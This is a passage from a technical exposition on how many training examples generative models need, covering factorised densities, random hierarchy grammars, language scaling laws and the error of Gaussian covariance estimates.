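$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac d2\cdot\frac{3}{2n}=\frac{3d}{4n}.$$

Reaching a total divergence of 0.01 takes 1,500 examples with 20 values and about 307,000 with 4,096 values. The load $n/d$ is 75 in both cases. A single table for all 20 values would take about 52 million examples.

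A learner that does not know the pairing can test all $d(d-1)/2$ candidate pairs for correlation. The chance of misclassifying any given pair falls exponentially with the number of examples $n$, so the number needed grows only as $\log d$, provided that no true pair is too weakly correlated.

Continuous values work the same way, except that the error of each pair falls more slowly. If the pair densities have two bounded derivatives, the worst-case divergence of one pair falls as $n^{-2/3}$, and the total is about $(d/2)\,n^{-2/3}$. Doubling $d$ or halving the error therefore takes 2.8 times as much data. The dimension multiplies the error but no longer appears in the exponent. Squared $W_2$ distances also add over independent groups, so 2,048 pairs that are each off by 0.01 in $W_2$ give a total $W_2$ distance of about 0.45.

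### Independent groups behind an unknown rotation

The groups may be harder to find than in this example. In *Single Hidden Layer Diffusion Models Provably Learn Simple Low-Dimensional Structure*, Boffi, Jacot and colleagues (2025) consider $K$ independent groups of variables behind an unknown rotation, so that every observed coordinate may mix all the groups. The score of such a distribution is a sum of $K$ functions, each depending on only one group's variables. Adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions preserves this form, because rotating the noise does not change its distribution.

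Their network has one hidden layer, and each neuron in it responds to a single direction in the data space. Different neurons can therefore line up with different groups. Boffi and colleagues allow any number of neurons but limit the network's Barron norm, roughly the total weight on all neurons together. They assume that each group has light tails and a score that changes at a bounded rate. If group $i$ has $d_i$ variables, the squared score error is then at most of order

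$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac Kn\right)^{2/(d_i+5)},$$

leaving out factors that do not involve $K$ or $n$. For pairs the exponent is $2/7$, so halving the KL divergence takes about 11 times as much data. The best possible exponent for a single pair under similar smoothness is $1/3$, which would make it 8 times.

The bound is much looser in its dependence on $d$. For pairs, the required $n$ contains the factor $d^2K^{9/2}$ with $K=d/2$, so doubling the number of coordinates raises the required $n$ at least 90-fold. This growth is still polynomial in $d$. The calculation for known pairs gave a 2.8-fold increase, and much of the difference may come from the proof.

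The theorem describes the network that exactly minimises the training loss under the norm limit, and finding that network is NP-hard in the worst case. To see what ordinary training does, Boffi and colleagues built data from independent pairs, each drawn from a mixture of four Gaussians at the corners of a randomly rotated square. They trained three networks by gradient descent for 250,000 steps. The network with one hidden layer reproduced the square as the number of pairs grew. A network with twice as many hidden neurons, all fixed at random, soon failed. A network with two trained hidden layers did best. The comparison is visual and covers only the first pair, so it does not show how the errors add up over all pairs.

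### Pieces that overlap

Neighbouring pixels depend on one another, and so do their neighbours, so an image doesn't split into independent groups. A weaker assumption is that the density is a product of overlapping factors,

$$p(x)=\prod_I g_I(x_I),$$

where each factor $g_I$ involves only a few coordinates. In a chain, for example, the factors are $g(x_1,x_2)$, $g(x_2,x_3)$ and so on. Every value can influence every other one through the chain, but no factor has more than two variables.

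Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models*, proved that a diffusion model can use this structure without knowing the factors. If the largest factor has $r$ variables and all factors have $s$ derivatives, the total variation error falls as $n^{-s/(2s+r)}$, up to logarithms. This is the worst-case rate for smooth densities, but with $r$ in place of $d$. With 20 coordinates and two derivatives, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for a chain and 4,096 times as much for an unstructured density.

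Noise makes the proof hard because averaging over the clean values links all the noised ones, so the noised density no longer splits into small factors. Kwon and colleagues showed that a sparse network that reuses its weights, as convolutional networks do, can still approximate the score efficiently. They hold $d$ fixed as $n$ grows, so the constants may depend on $d$ in any way. Like Boffi and colleagues, they analyse the exact minimiser of the training loss.

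Suppose we draw the coordinates as points and link those that share a factor. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) identifies the effective dimension $r$ with the size of the largest clique, meaning the largest set of points that are all linked to one another. For any tree, $r$ is 2. For an image in which each pixel is linked to its eight nearest neighbours, it is 4, whatever the image's size. For a sequence in which each value is linked directly to the previous 20, it is 21, and if the density has two derivatives, halving the total variation error takes about 5,800 times as much data.

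Kwon and colleagues argue that such models suit images because nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones weakly. But the models rely on a stronger assumption, that once we know a wide enough ring of pixels around a region, the rest of the picture gives no further information about that region. Portraits violate this assumption because one eye's colour predicts the other's, while the skin between them reveals little about either. A model with small cliques cannot represent this dependence unless it includes hidden variables, such as "eye colour", that several parts of the picture share.

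### Few plausible distributions

Factor models can be learned from few samples because they rule out most distributions in advance. Goyal and Póczos express this idea without reference to coordinates. They treat the true distribution as a draw from a prior, a probability distribution over distributions, and measure how concentrated that prior is. The prior has sparse dimension $k$ if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every set $A$ of distributions and every fraction $\varepsilon$, some subset of $A$ has at least $\varepsilon$ of $A$'s prior probability and a diameter of at most $c\,\varepsilon^{1/k}$ times $A$'s.

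If probability is spread uniformly over a $k$-dimensional cube, a smaller cube inside it with sides $\varepsilon^{1/k}$ times as long contains a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability. A family with finitely many parameters therefore has a $k$ no larger than the number of parameters, which is $3d/2$ for the binary pairs. The tiny ripples behind the worst-case rates have no finite $k$, because the number of equally likely ripple patterns keeps growing with $n$.

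For a known prior, the average total variation error of the best method is about $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Four times as much data halves the error in any dimension, although $k$ may grow with $d$. The upper bound assumes that the ratio between any two candidate densities is bounded. Goyal and Póczos relax this condition enough to cover Gaussians with an unknown mean, but their proof then requires $n$ to grow faster than $e^{\sqrt d}$, which is about $10^{28}$ for 4,096 coordinates. Estimating the mean by averaging the examples achieves $\sqrt{k/n}$ in that case without this requirement.

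They expect real image distributions to have a sparse prior. The set of all dog pictures, or all pictures of one breed, would be a likely target, while dog pictures with one particular pixel blacked out would not. As an analogy, they calculate a sparse dimension of 1.2 for the clustering of dark matter, but they give no estimate for images. Their estimator searches for the region of distributions with the highest probability given the data, which is not a practical training method.

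### Grammars and the random hierarchy model

Language suggests a more specific structure, in which letters form words, words form phrases and phrases form sentences. A context-free grammar describes this with rules that replace a hidden symbol with a string of other symbols. The random hierarchy model is a simplified grammar with $L$ levels. Each rule replaces one symbol with $b$ symbols from the level below, so the finished string has $d=b^L$ tokens. Each level has $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, chosen at random when the grammar is created and then fixed. No two symbols can produce the same string of $b$ symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can recover all the hidden symbols from the finished string.

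Here is a small case with $b=2$, $L=2$, $v=3$ and $m=2$.

| Top symbol | Becomes | Middle symbol | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PQ or RP | P | 12 or 31 |
| B | QR or PP | Q | 23 or 11 |
| C | QQ or RR | R | 21 or 33 |

A can become PQ, which can become 1223. The grammar allows 24 of the 81 possible strings of four digits. The string 1321 breaks a bottom rule because no middle symbol becomes 13. The string 1221 follows the bottom rules but breaks a top rule, because its halves come from P and R, and no top symbol becomes PR.

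A learner receives only the digits, but it can work out the middle symbols from them. After 12 or 31, the third digit is 1 half the time. After 23 or 11, it is 2 half the time, and after 21 or 33, it is 3 half the time. Pairs with the same hidden parent have the same statistics, so the learner can sort the six pairs into three groups by counting. It can then replace each pair with its group and look for rules one level up.

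Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated how many examples this takes by comparing a signal with its noise. At level $\ell$, the signal is the correlation between a token and a group of hidden symbols that the learner has already worked out. Every random choice of rule on the path between them dilutes it, and its typical size is $(v^3m^{\ell+2})^{-1/2}$. Each combination of token and group has a probability of about $1/(v^2m)$, so its observed frequency fluctuates by about $(v^2mn)^{-1/2}$. The signal exceeds the noise when

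$$n\gtrsim v\,m^{\ell+1}.$$

The number of examples needed to learn the top level grows with $m$ as $m^{L+1}=m\,d^{\log m/\log b}$, a power of the string length $d$. With $b=2$, $L=4$, $v=8$ and $m=4$, the grammar has 128 rules and generates about 8.6 billion different strings of 16 tokens. Ignoring constants, the learner needs 32 examples for the bottom rules, because it only has to see each valid pair, and 512, 2,048 and 8,192 for the successively higher levels. Doubling the string length to 32 adds a level and multiplies the number of examples needed for the top level by four, while the number of valid strings rises to about $4\times10^{19}$.

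To test the prediction, Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on datasets of different sizes, using noise that replaced tokens with random ones. The network was a convolutional U-Net, which compresses its input in stages and expands it again, with one stage per level of the grammar. They stopped training when the error on held-out strings stopped falling, and checked that the models had not memorised their data. They then generated 1,024 strings from each model and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level. The models learned the bottom rules first and the higher ones with more data, in agreement with $m^{\ell+1}$. In two-level grammars, the number of examples at which half the generated strings obeyed the top rules grew roughly as $m^3$, as predicted. The number of examples needed by a simple clustering program based on correlations grew in the same way.

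The count of valid strings measures only part of the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. A string that breaks a rule has probability zero under the grammar, so when half the strings break the top rules, the total variation distance is still at least 0.5. But a program that always printed the same valid string would satisfy the rules at every level. Favero and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring correlations between tokens in the generated strings, which approached the theoretical values at about $10^5$ training examples.

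### Whether training finds the hierarchy

The calculation shows when the data contain the information. The experiments support the assumption that a U-Net learns the rules at that point. Favero and colleagues proved a small part of this assumption: one step of gradient descent on a linear network picks up the correlations needed for the lowest hidden symbols.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved more for a related task, naming the top symbol of a given string. A deep convolutional network learns to do this from about $m^L$ labelled examples in a polynomial number of gradient steps. Shallow networks appear to need about $m^d$ examples, but this is still a conjecture. Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time, starting from the bottom, and choose an architecture that matches the known branching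 number $b$. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) removes the need to know the hierarchy, but its proof relies on a rich set of labels. Neither theorem covers generative training, which has no labels.

Real data also show learning in stages. Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters on about $10^{10}$ tokens of web text. Until the model had trained on about $7\times10^7$ tokens, its output showed no measurable correlation between tokens. After that, the range of the correlations grew steadily. For an image model, they compared real and generated pictures using the layers of a separate classification network. The pictures matched first in the early layers, which respond to local features, and later in the deeper ones. Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), also reports that both image and text models show a phase transition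 during generation that the grammar theory predicts.

This is indirect evidence for a grammar, because a model would probably learn small scales before large ones from any data with strong short-range and weak long-range correlations. Real sentences also have ambiguous words and branches of unequal length, both of which the random hierarchy model excludes.

### Text and the size of the corpus

Text offers a more direct test, because language models assign a probability to each token given the ones before it. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the KL divergence for a text of $T$ tokens is a sum:

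$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}\right].$$

Each term is an excess loss, the amount by which the model's average loss at that position exceeds the lowest possible loss. That minimum is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true distribution. The errors add up over tokens as they did over pairs, so an excess of 0.01 per token gives a divergence of 10 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

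How fast does the excess fall as the corpus grows? Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the rate from two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens at distance $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-\beta}$. A corpus of $N$ tokens can reveal correlations only down to about $N^{-1/2}$, so the model can make use of context up to a horizon of about $N^{1/(2\beta)}$ tokens. The conditional entropy given the previous $t$ tokens falls towards its limit as $t^{-\gamma}$. Inserting the horizon for $t$ gives

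$$\text{excess loss per token}\ \propto\ N^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows of the table follow from the exponents.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
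| Corpus growth that doubles the horizon | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Corpus growth that halves the excess loss | 42 times | 136 times |

Transformers trained from scratch on corpora of different sizes improved at about the predicted rates. The curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single curve after rescaling with the same two exponents. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon, so most of the error comes from missing the context beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that the error within the horizon falls faster than the overall loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens.

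The prediction uses both raw text and trained models. Counting tokens gives $\beta$, but there are far too many possible contexts to estimate the entropies by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore obtained $\gamma$ from the losses of their best trained models, and found similar values for several architectures. They also rescaled the whole loss without subtracting its limiting value, so they tested the excess loss only indirectly. This method works only while the loss is well above that limit.

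Other statistics of text might explain the same power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It then derives a power law for vocabulary growth, then one for the entropy of long passages, and finally one for the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues consider this model highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependence. They also cite experiments on random walks over graphs, in which the loss followed a power law even though the data had no explicit one.

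The exponent can also depend on the network. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues trained networks to predict the last token of strings from the random hierarchy model. Convolutional networks improved faster with data than transformers did, because they apply the same weights at every position and can combine evidence from the whole string. Some learners can therefore exceed the limit set by the correlation between two fixed positions.

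In the experiments on real text, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. With the TinyStories exponent, extending it from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text, if the power law held that far. On WikiText, the correlations already decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.

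## Learning a Gaussian: why the distance decides between d and d squared

Most of the bounds so far leave out constants, so we know how the number of examples grows with the dimension but not what the number is. For a Gaussian distribution we can calculate the number itself. Suppose that the truth is a Gaussian with mean zero and an unknown covariance $\Sigma$, and that the model is a Gaussian with the sample covariance

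$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top .$$

This model is Gaussian, like the true distribution, so all of its error comes from estimating the covariance from a limited number of examples. A fixed multiple of $d$ examples is enough to get the variance roughly right in every direction, but approximating the whole distribution in total variation takes a multiple of $d^2$.

### What a linear diffusion model learns

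A diffusion model with a linear denoiser ends up as this same Gaussian. Let the denoiser multiply the noisy input $y=x+\sigma z$ by a matrix $W$. Its mean squared error, averaged over the training set and the noise, is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-W)\,\hat\Sigma\,(I-W)^\top\big]+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[WW^\top\big],$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The training examples affect this error only through $\hat\Sigma$, so two training sets with the same sample covariance produce the same denoiser. The minimum is at $W=\hat\Sigma(\hat\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, which multiplies the component of $y$ along each eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. That is the ideal denoiser for a Gaussian with covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and the reverse process therefore generates that Gaussian.

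Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, worked this out for denoisers that also learn the mean. Each sampling step applies a linear map to the current point and may add Gaussian noise, so the output stays Gaussian. Its mean and covariance match those of the training set, with an error of order one over the number of steps. That error, or a penalty on large weights, effectively adds a small constant $c$ to every eigenvalue of the covariance. Gradient descent finds the best weights because the loss has a single minimum.

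Restricting the model to linear denoisers prevents it from learning the empirical score, which would copy the training set, and greatly reduces the number of examples needed. A histogram, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, needs a number of examples exponential in $d$ even if the true distribution is a single Gaussian (Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues, 2019, *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures*).

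### The eigenvalues of a sample covariance

The model is easier to compare with the truth after rescaling the data so that every direction has variance one. Multiplying each data point by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance, turns the truth into a standard Gaussian. The model becomes a Gaussian with covariance $S$, the sample covariance of $n$ standard Gaussian vectors. Rescaling does not change KL divergence or total variation, so the model's error in either one does not depend on $\Sigma$. Photographs of faces and pure static would need the same number of examples if both were Gaussian. A single strong hidden factor makes no difference either, since the rescaling removes it. The argument requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible. If some pixels are always black, $d$ should count only the directions in which the data vary.

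With unlimited data, every eigenvalue of $S$ would be 1. With $n$ examples the eigenvalues spread out around 1, and the Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes how. When $n$ and $d$ are both large and $g=n/d$ is the load, a histogram of the eigenvalues approaches the density

$$\frac{g}{2\pi x}\sqrt{(\lambda_+-x)(x-\lambda_-)},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\left(1\pm\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

The formula holds for $g\ge1$ and $x$ between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. At $n=2d$ the edges are 0.086 and 2.91, so the model has less than a tenth of the correct variance in some directions and almost three times the correct variance in others. At $n=10d$ the edges are 0.47 and 1.73.

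These errors are surprisingly large given how easy it is to estimate a single variance. With $d=4{,}096$ and $n=10d$, the sample variance along a direction chosen in advance is typically within 0.7% of the truth. But the eigenvectors of $S$ depend on the training set, and the leading one is the direction in which that set varies most. In 4,096 dimensions there are so many directions that some look far too variable by chance and others far too flat, although the average eigenvalue is still correct.

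### The KL divergence

Write $s_1,\dots,s_d$ for the eigenvalues of $S$. The KL divergence from model to truth is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\left(s_i-1-\log s_i\right).$$

The eigenvalues of $S$ average to 1 over training sets, so the expected divergence is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log\det S]$, where $\log\det S$ is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms.

We can find this determinant from a picture of volumes. Arrange the rescaled training set as a table with one row per example and one column per coordinate. Each column is then a vector in $n$ dimensions, and the determinant of $nS$ is the squared volume of the slanted box that the $d$ columns span. The squared length of the first column is about $n$. The next column adds only its component at right angles to the first, which has one dimension fewer to vary in and a squared length of about $n-1$. After $k$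 columns, the next one adds about $n-k$. Dividing by $n$ each time gives

$$\log\det S\approx\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\log\left(1-\frac kn\right).$$

Replacing the sum with an integral gives the divergence per coordinate for $n>d$:

$$\frac1d\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\approx\frac12\left[1+(g-1)\log\left(1-\frac1g\right)\right].$$

If $n$ is much larger than $d$, each logarithm in the sum is close to $-k/n$. Since $0+1+\dots+(d-1)$ is about $d^2/2$, the total divergence is about $d^2/(4n)$, or $d/(4n)$ per coordinate. Merger and Goldt obtained the same limit with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging logarithms.

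The divergence from truth to model, which appears in the bound for diffusion models, also involves the average of $1/s_i$. This average is $g/(g-1)$, and the divergence per coordinate is $\frac12\left[\frac1{g-1}-1-(g-1)\log(1-\frac1g)\right]$. Directions where the model has too little variance add more to this divergence than to the one from model to truth, but the two are nearly equal once $n$ is well above $d$.

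| Load $n/d$ | Edges of the eigenvalues | KL per coordinate, model to truth | KL per coordinate, truth to model | $d/(4n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 4 | 0.500 | infinite | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.086 and 2.91 | 0.153 | 0.347 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.47 and 1.73 | 0.0259 | 0.0297 | 0.0250 |
| 100 | 0.81 and 1.21 | 0.00251 | 0.00254 | 0.00250 |

The total also follows from counting parameters. When estimating a probability table, each free entry added $1/(2n)$ to the divergence. A covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, so at the same rate the total is $d(d+1)/(4n)$. Estimating the mean adds $d$ parameters and $d/(2n)$ to the divergence, which is negligible by comparison.

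To check that the covariance drops out, Merger and Goldt simulated Gaussians with several power-law spectra and with covariances taken from CelebA, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Above $n=d$ the divergences followed the same line in all cases, until the small constant $c$ stopped them from falling further. This constant does not scale with the data, so once it is comparable to the smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, the model gives those directions too much variance, however many examples it has.

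### Fewer examples than coordinates

The sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ fails completely when $n<d$. The $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions, so $\hat\Sigma$ has at least $d-n$ zero eigenvalues. All samples from the model lie in a lower-dimensional subspace that has probability zero under the true distribution. The total variation distance is therefore 1, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

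A model's covariance matrix can have a zero eigenvalue even when every entry is close to the true value. *The minimax learning rates of normal and Ising undirected graphical models* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives an example with two coordinates of variance one. If their true covariance is $-0.99$ and the model has $-1$, the entry is off by only 0.01. But the model's two coordinates always add up to exactly zero, which has probability zero under the true distribution, so the total variation distance is again 1.

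Adding the constant $c$ to the eigenvalues makes the divergence finite but still large. With a true variance of one and $c=0.0001$, each missing direction contributes about 4.1 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. At $n=d/2$ the total is about 2.2 nats per coordinate, compared with 0.15 at $n=2d$. A larger $c$ helps when data are scarce because it gives the missing directions a more plausible variance. Merger and Goldt found that the best value of $c$ shrinks as the training set grows. The contribution of the missing directions also depends on how fast the spectrum decays, because missing a direction with little true variance adds less to the divergence.

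### A small error in every coordinate adds up

For the 64-by-64 pictures, with $d=4{,}096$ and a training set of 100,000, the load is about 24. The divergence totals about 42.5 nats over all coordinates, although the fit looks good at about 0.01 nats per coordinate.

The bound $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, known as Pinsker's inequality, is no use at this size, since it only limits the total variation distance to 4.6. The Hellinger affinity gives a bound from the other side. It measures how far two densities overlap:

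$$\int\sqrt{p(x)\,\hat p(x)}\,dx=\prod_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{2\sqrt{s_i}}{1+s_i}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The affinity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. The total variation distance equals one minus the integral of the smaller of the two densities. The smaller density never exceeds the square root of the product of the two, so the distance is at least one minus the affinity.

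At $n=100{,}000$ the eigenvalues typically differ from 1 by about 0.2. An eigenvalue of 1.2 contributes a factor of 0.998 to the product, which has little effect on its own, but there are 4,096 factors. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, their product is about $e^{-10.8}$, or 0.00002, so the total variation distance is at least 0.99998. Someone who knew both densities could tell from a single picture whether it came from the model or the true distribution, with less than about one chance in 100,000 of being wrong.

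Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1 when the total divergence is at most 0.02. Setting $d(d+1)/(4n)=0.02$ gives $n\approx210$ million, or about 51,000 examples per coordinate. The table shows the cases in between. Its last column gives the total variation distance, which is about $2\Phi(\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2})-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This approximation holds because the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum of thousands of small terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian.

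| Examples $n$ | Load $n/d$ | Largest relative error in variance, any direction | Total KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2 | 191% | 628 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 45% | 42.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 244 | 13% | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| 10 million | 2,441 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 210 million | 51,270 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The entries in the third column, $\lambda_+-1=d/n+2\sqrt{d/n}$, depend only on the load. They hold for any invertible covariance, because the ratio of learned to true variance along any direction lies between the two edges. Getting every variance within 10% takes about $420\,d$ examples, or 1.7 million here, and doubling the dimension would double that number. The last two columns depend on $d^2/n$, so keeping their entries the same in twice the dimension would take four times as many examples.

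For data with equal variance in all directions, Maillard and Goldt's maximum-sliced distance behaves as in the third column, so it is small once $n$ is a large multiple of $d$.

How much the $d^2$ matters depends on what people do with the samples. For a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at a fixed position, the model's distribution is a Gaussian with the sample covariance of those 64 pixels, so the same formulas apply with 64 in place of $d$. At $n=100{,}000$ the patch's divergence is about 0.01 nats and its total variation distance is at most 0.07, so a statistic that depends only on this patch will be nearly right. The picture divides into 64 such patches, and their divergences add up to less than one nat, so nearly all of the 42.5 nats comes from errors in how the patches vary together.

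The loss on held-out data can also hide the remaining error. Merger and Goldt found that the denoising loss on unseen examples levels off once $n$ is of the order of $d$, both for linear denoisers and for U-nets trained on photographs. Beyond that point, the KL divergence still falls for linear models, and the U-nets' outputs keep getting closer to those of a reference model trained on the largest available dataset. Most of the loss comes from noise that no denoiser can remove, and the part that more data would reduce is too small to notice in comparison.

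### Why no method avoids the square

For an arbitrary Gaussian, no method can improve on the sample covariance by more than a constant factor in the number of examples needed. On the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are both necessary and sufficient to achieve a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$. Devroye and colleagues express this as a rate of order $d/\sqrt n$, which is the smallest expected distance that any method can guarantee for every Gaussian once $n$ exceeds $d^2$.

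The proof that $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice starts from the fact that, with a constant times $d/\alpha^2$ examples, all eigenvalues of $S$ lie within $\alpha$ of 1 with high probability. Each eigenvalue then contributes at most $\alpha^2/2$ to the KL divergence, so the total is at most $d\alpha^2/2$, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\alpha\sqrt d/2$. This bound equals $\varepsilon$ when $\alpha = 2\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, so a constant times $d^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ examples suffice. One factor of $d$ comes from estimating every direction to a fixed accuracy, and the other from having to improve that accuracy as $d$ grows, because the errors add up.

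For the lower bound, Devroye and colleagues constructed a large family of Gaussians that are hard to tell apart. Each has an inverse covariance matrix with ones on the diagonal and either $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ in each entry off the diagonal, with $m=d(d-1)/2$ independent signs. A result from coding theory gives a set of at least $2^{m/5}$ sign patterns, any two of which differ in at least a sixth of the signs.

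Let $\delta=0.05/\sqrt n$. The KL divergence between any two members of the family is at most $8m\delta^2$, so $n$ examples provide at most $8nm\delta^2=0.02\,m$ nats of information about the true pattern. Identifying it takes about $0.14\,m$ nats, the logarithm of the number of patterns. The learner will therefore usually choose the wrong pattern, and the Gaussians for any two patterns are at least a constant times $\delta\sqrt m$ apart in total variation distance, which is of the order of $d/\sqrt n$. The difficulty comes from the number of signs, much as the many small ripples made smooth densities hard to learn. It doesn't come from extreme shapes, since all the eigenvalues of the covariances lie between 2/3 and 2.

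The last step of this proof uses the total variation distance between two Gaussians. This distance has no general closed form, but *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (2018) gives upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. For the rescaled model and truth, the distance is on the order of $\min(1, \|S-I\|_F)$, where $\|S-I\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $S-I$. Each of the $d^2$ entries is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so this norm is about $d/\sqrt n$. The largest error along any single direction is only about $2\sqrt{d/n}$.

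A learner can do better if it knows something about the covariance in advance. Devroye and colleagues proved that if the variables form a known network with $m$ links, and all the dependence runs through those links, the number of examples is of the order of $(m+d)/\varepsilon^2$. If only the number of links is known, the upper bound grows by a factor of $\log d$. At the price of $1/(2n)$ per parameter, a total divergence of 0.02 takes 25 examples per parameter:

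| What the learner has to estimate, with $d=4{,}096$ | Parameters | Examples for a total KL of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The variances of independent pixels | 4,096 | 102,000 |
| Variances and links between neighbouring pixels, including diagonal neighbours | 20,098 | 502,000 |
| An arbitrary covariance | 8,390,656 | 210 million |

Learning only the mean, with a known covariance, takes the same number of samples as learning the variances of independent pixels. To benefit from a known network, the learner has to use a model whose inverse covariance is zero wherever there is no link, because the sample covariance doesn't use the network.

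Real training sets also contain damaged or mislabelled examples, and no real distribution is exactly Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, allow an adversary to replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set. The ordinary sample mean can then be off by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, even after the learner has discarded obvious outliers. Their polynomial-time method reduces the total variation error to about $\varepsilon\log^{3/2}(1/\varepsilon)$ in any dimension, and it still needs only $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

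Mixtures of Gaussians can fit many more shapes of data, including clusters. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that learning a mixture of $k$ Gaussians to within $\varepsilon$ in total variation takes on the order of $kd^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, again up to logarithmic factors. For the KL divergence from truth to model, they proved that no fixed number of examples is enough for every mixture. One component may have so little probability that no training example comes from it, and it may lie arbitrarily far from the others. Missing it hardly changes the total variation distance but can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large.

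## How the shape of the spectrum changes the count

When the eigenvalues of the covariance decay quickly, a few directions hold most of the variance. For a Gaussian, whether a learner then needs only enough examples for those directions depends on the distance used to measure error. With 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 examples, the total KL divergence is about 42.5 nats whatever the spectrum. The Wasserstein error is 10% of the data's typical size if all directions have equal variance, but only 0.6% if the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/k^2$.

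### Two effective dimensions

The effective rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one:

$$r(\Sigma)=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}{\lambda_1}.$$

It is the number of directions, each as strong as the leading one, that would add up to the same total variance. The degrees of freedom instead depend on a noise level $s$:

$$\mathrm{df}(s)=\sum_{k=1}^d\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+s}.$$

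A direction counts as almost 1 if its variance is far above $s$, as 1/2 if its variance equals $s$, and as almost 0 if its variance is far below $s$. The table gives both measures for $d=4{,}096$, with the largest eigenvalue set to 1.

| | Flat spectrum | $\lambda_k=1/k$ | $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 4,096 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Degrees of freedom at $s=0.01$ | 4,055 | 373 | 15 |
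| Degrees of freedom at $s=0.0001$ | 4,096 | 3,433 | 154 |

Doubling the number of coordinates doubles the effective rank of the flat spectrum, but raises that of the $1/k$ spectrum only to 9.6 and leaves that of the $1/k^2$ spectrum at 1.6. Before the doubling, the $1/k$ spectrum has an effective rank below 9, but it has thousands of degrees of freedom at a fine enough scale, because its many weak directions still vary by more than the noise.

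### The largest error in any variance

The effective rank determines how well the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ approximates the true one in operator norm. For a difference between two covariances, the operator norm $\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|$ is the largest error in variance along any direction. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved that for Gaussian data

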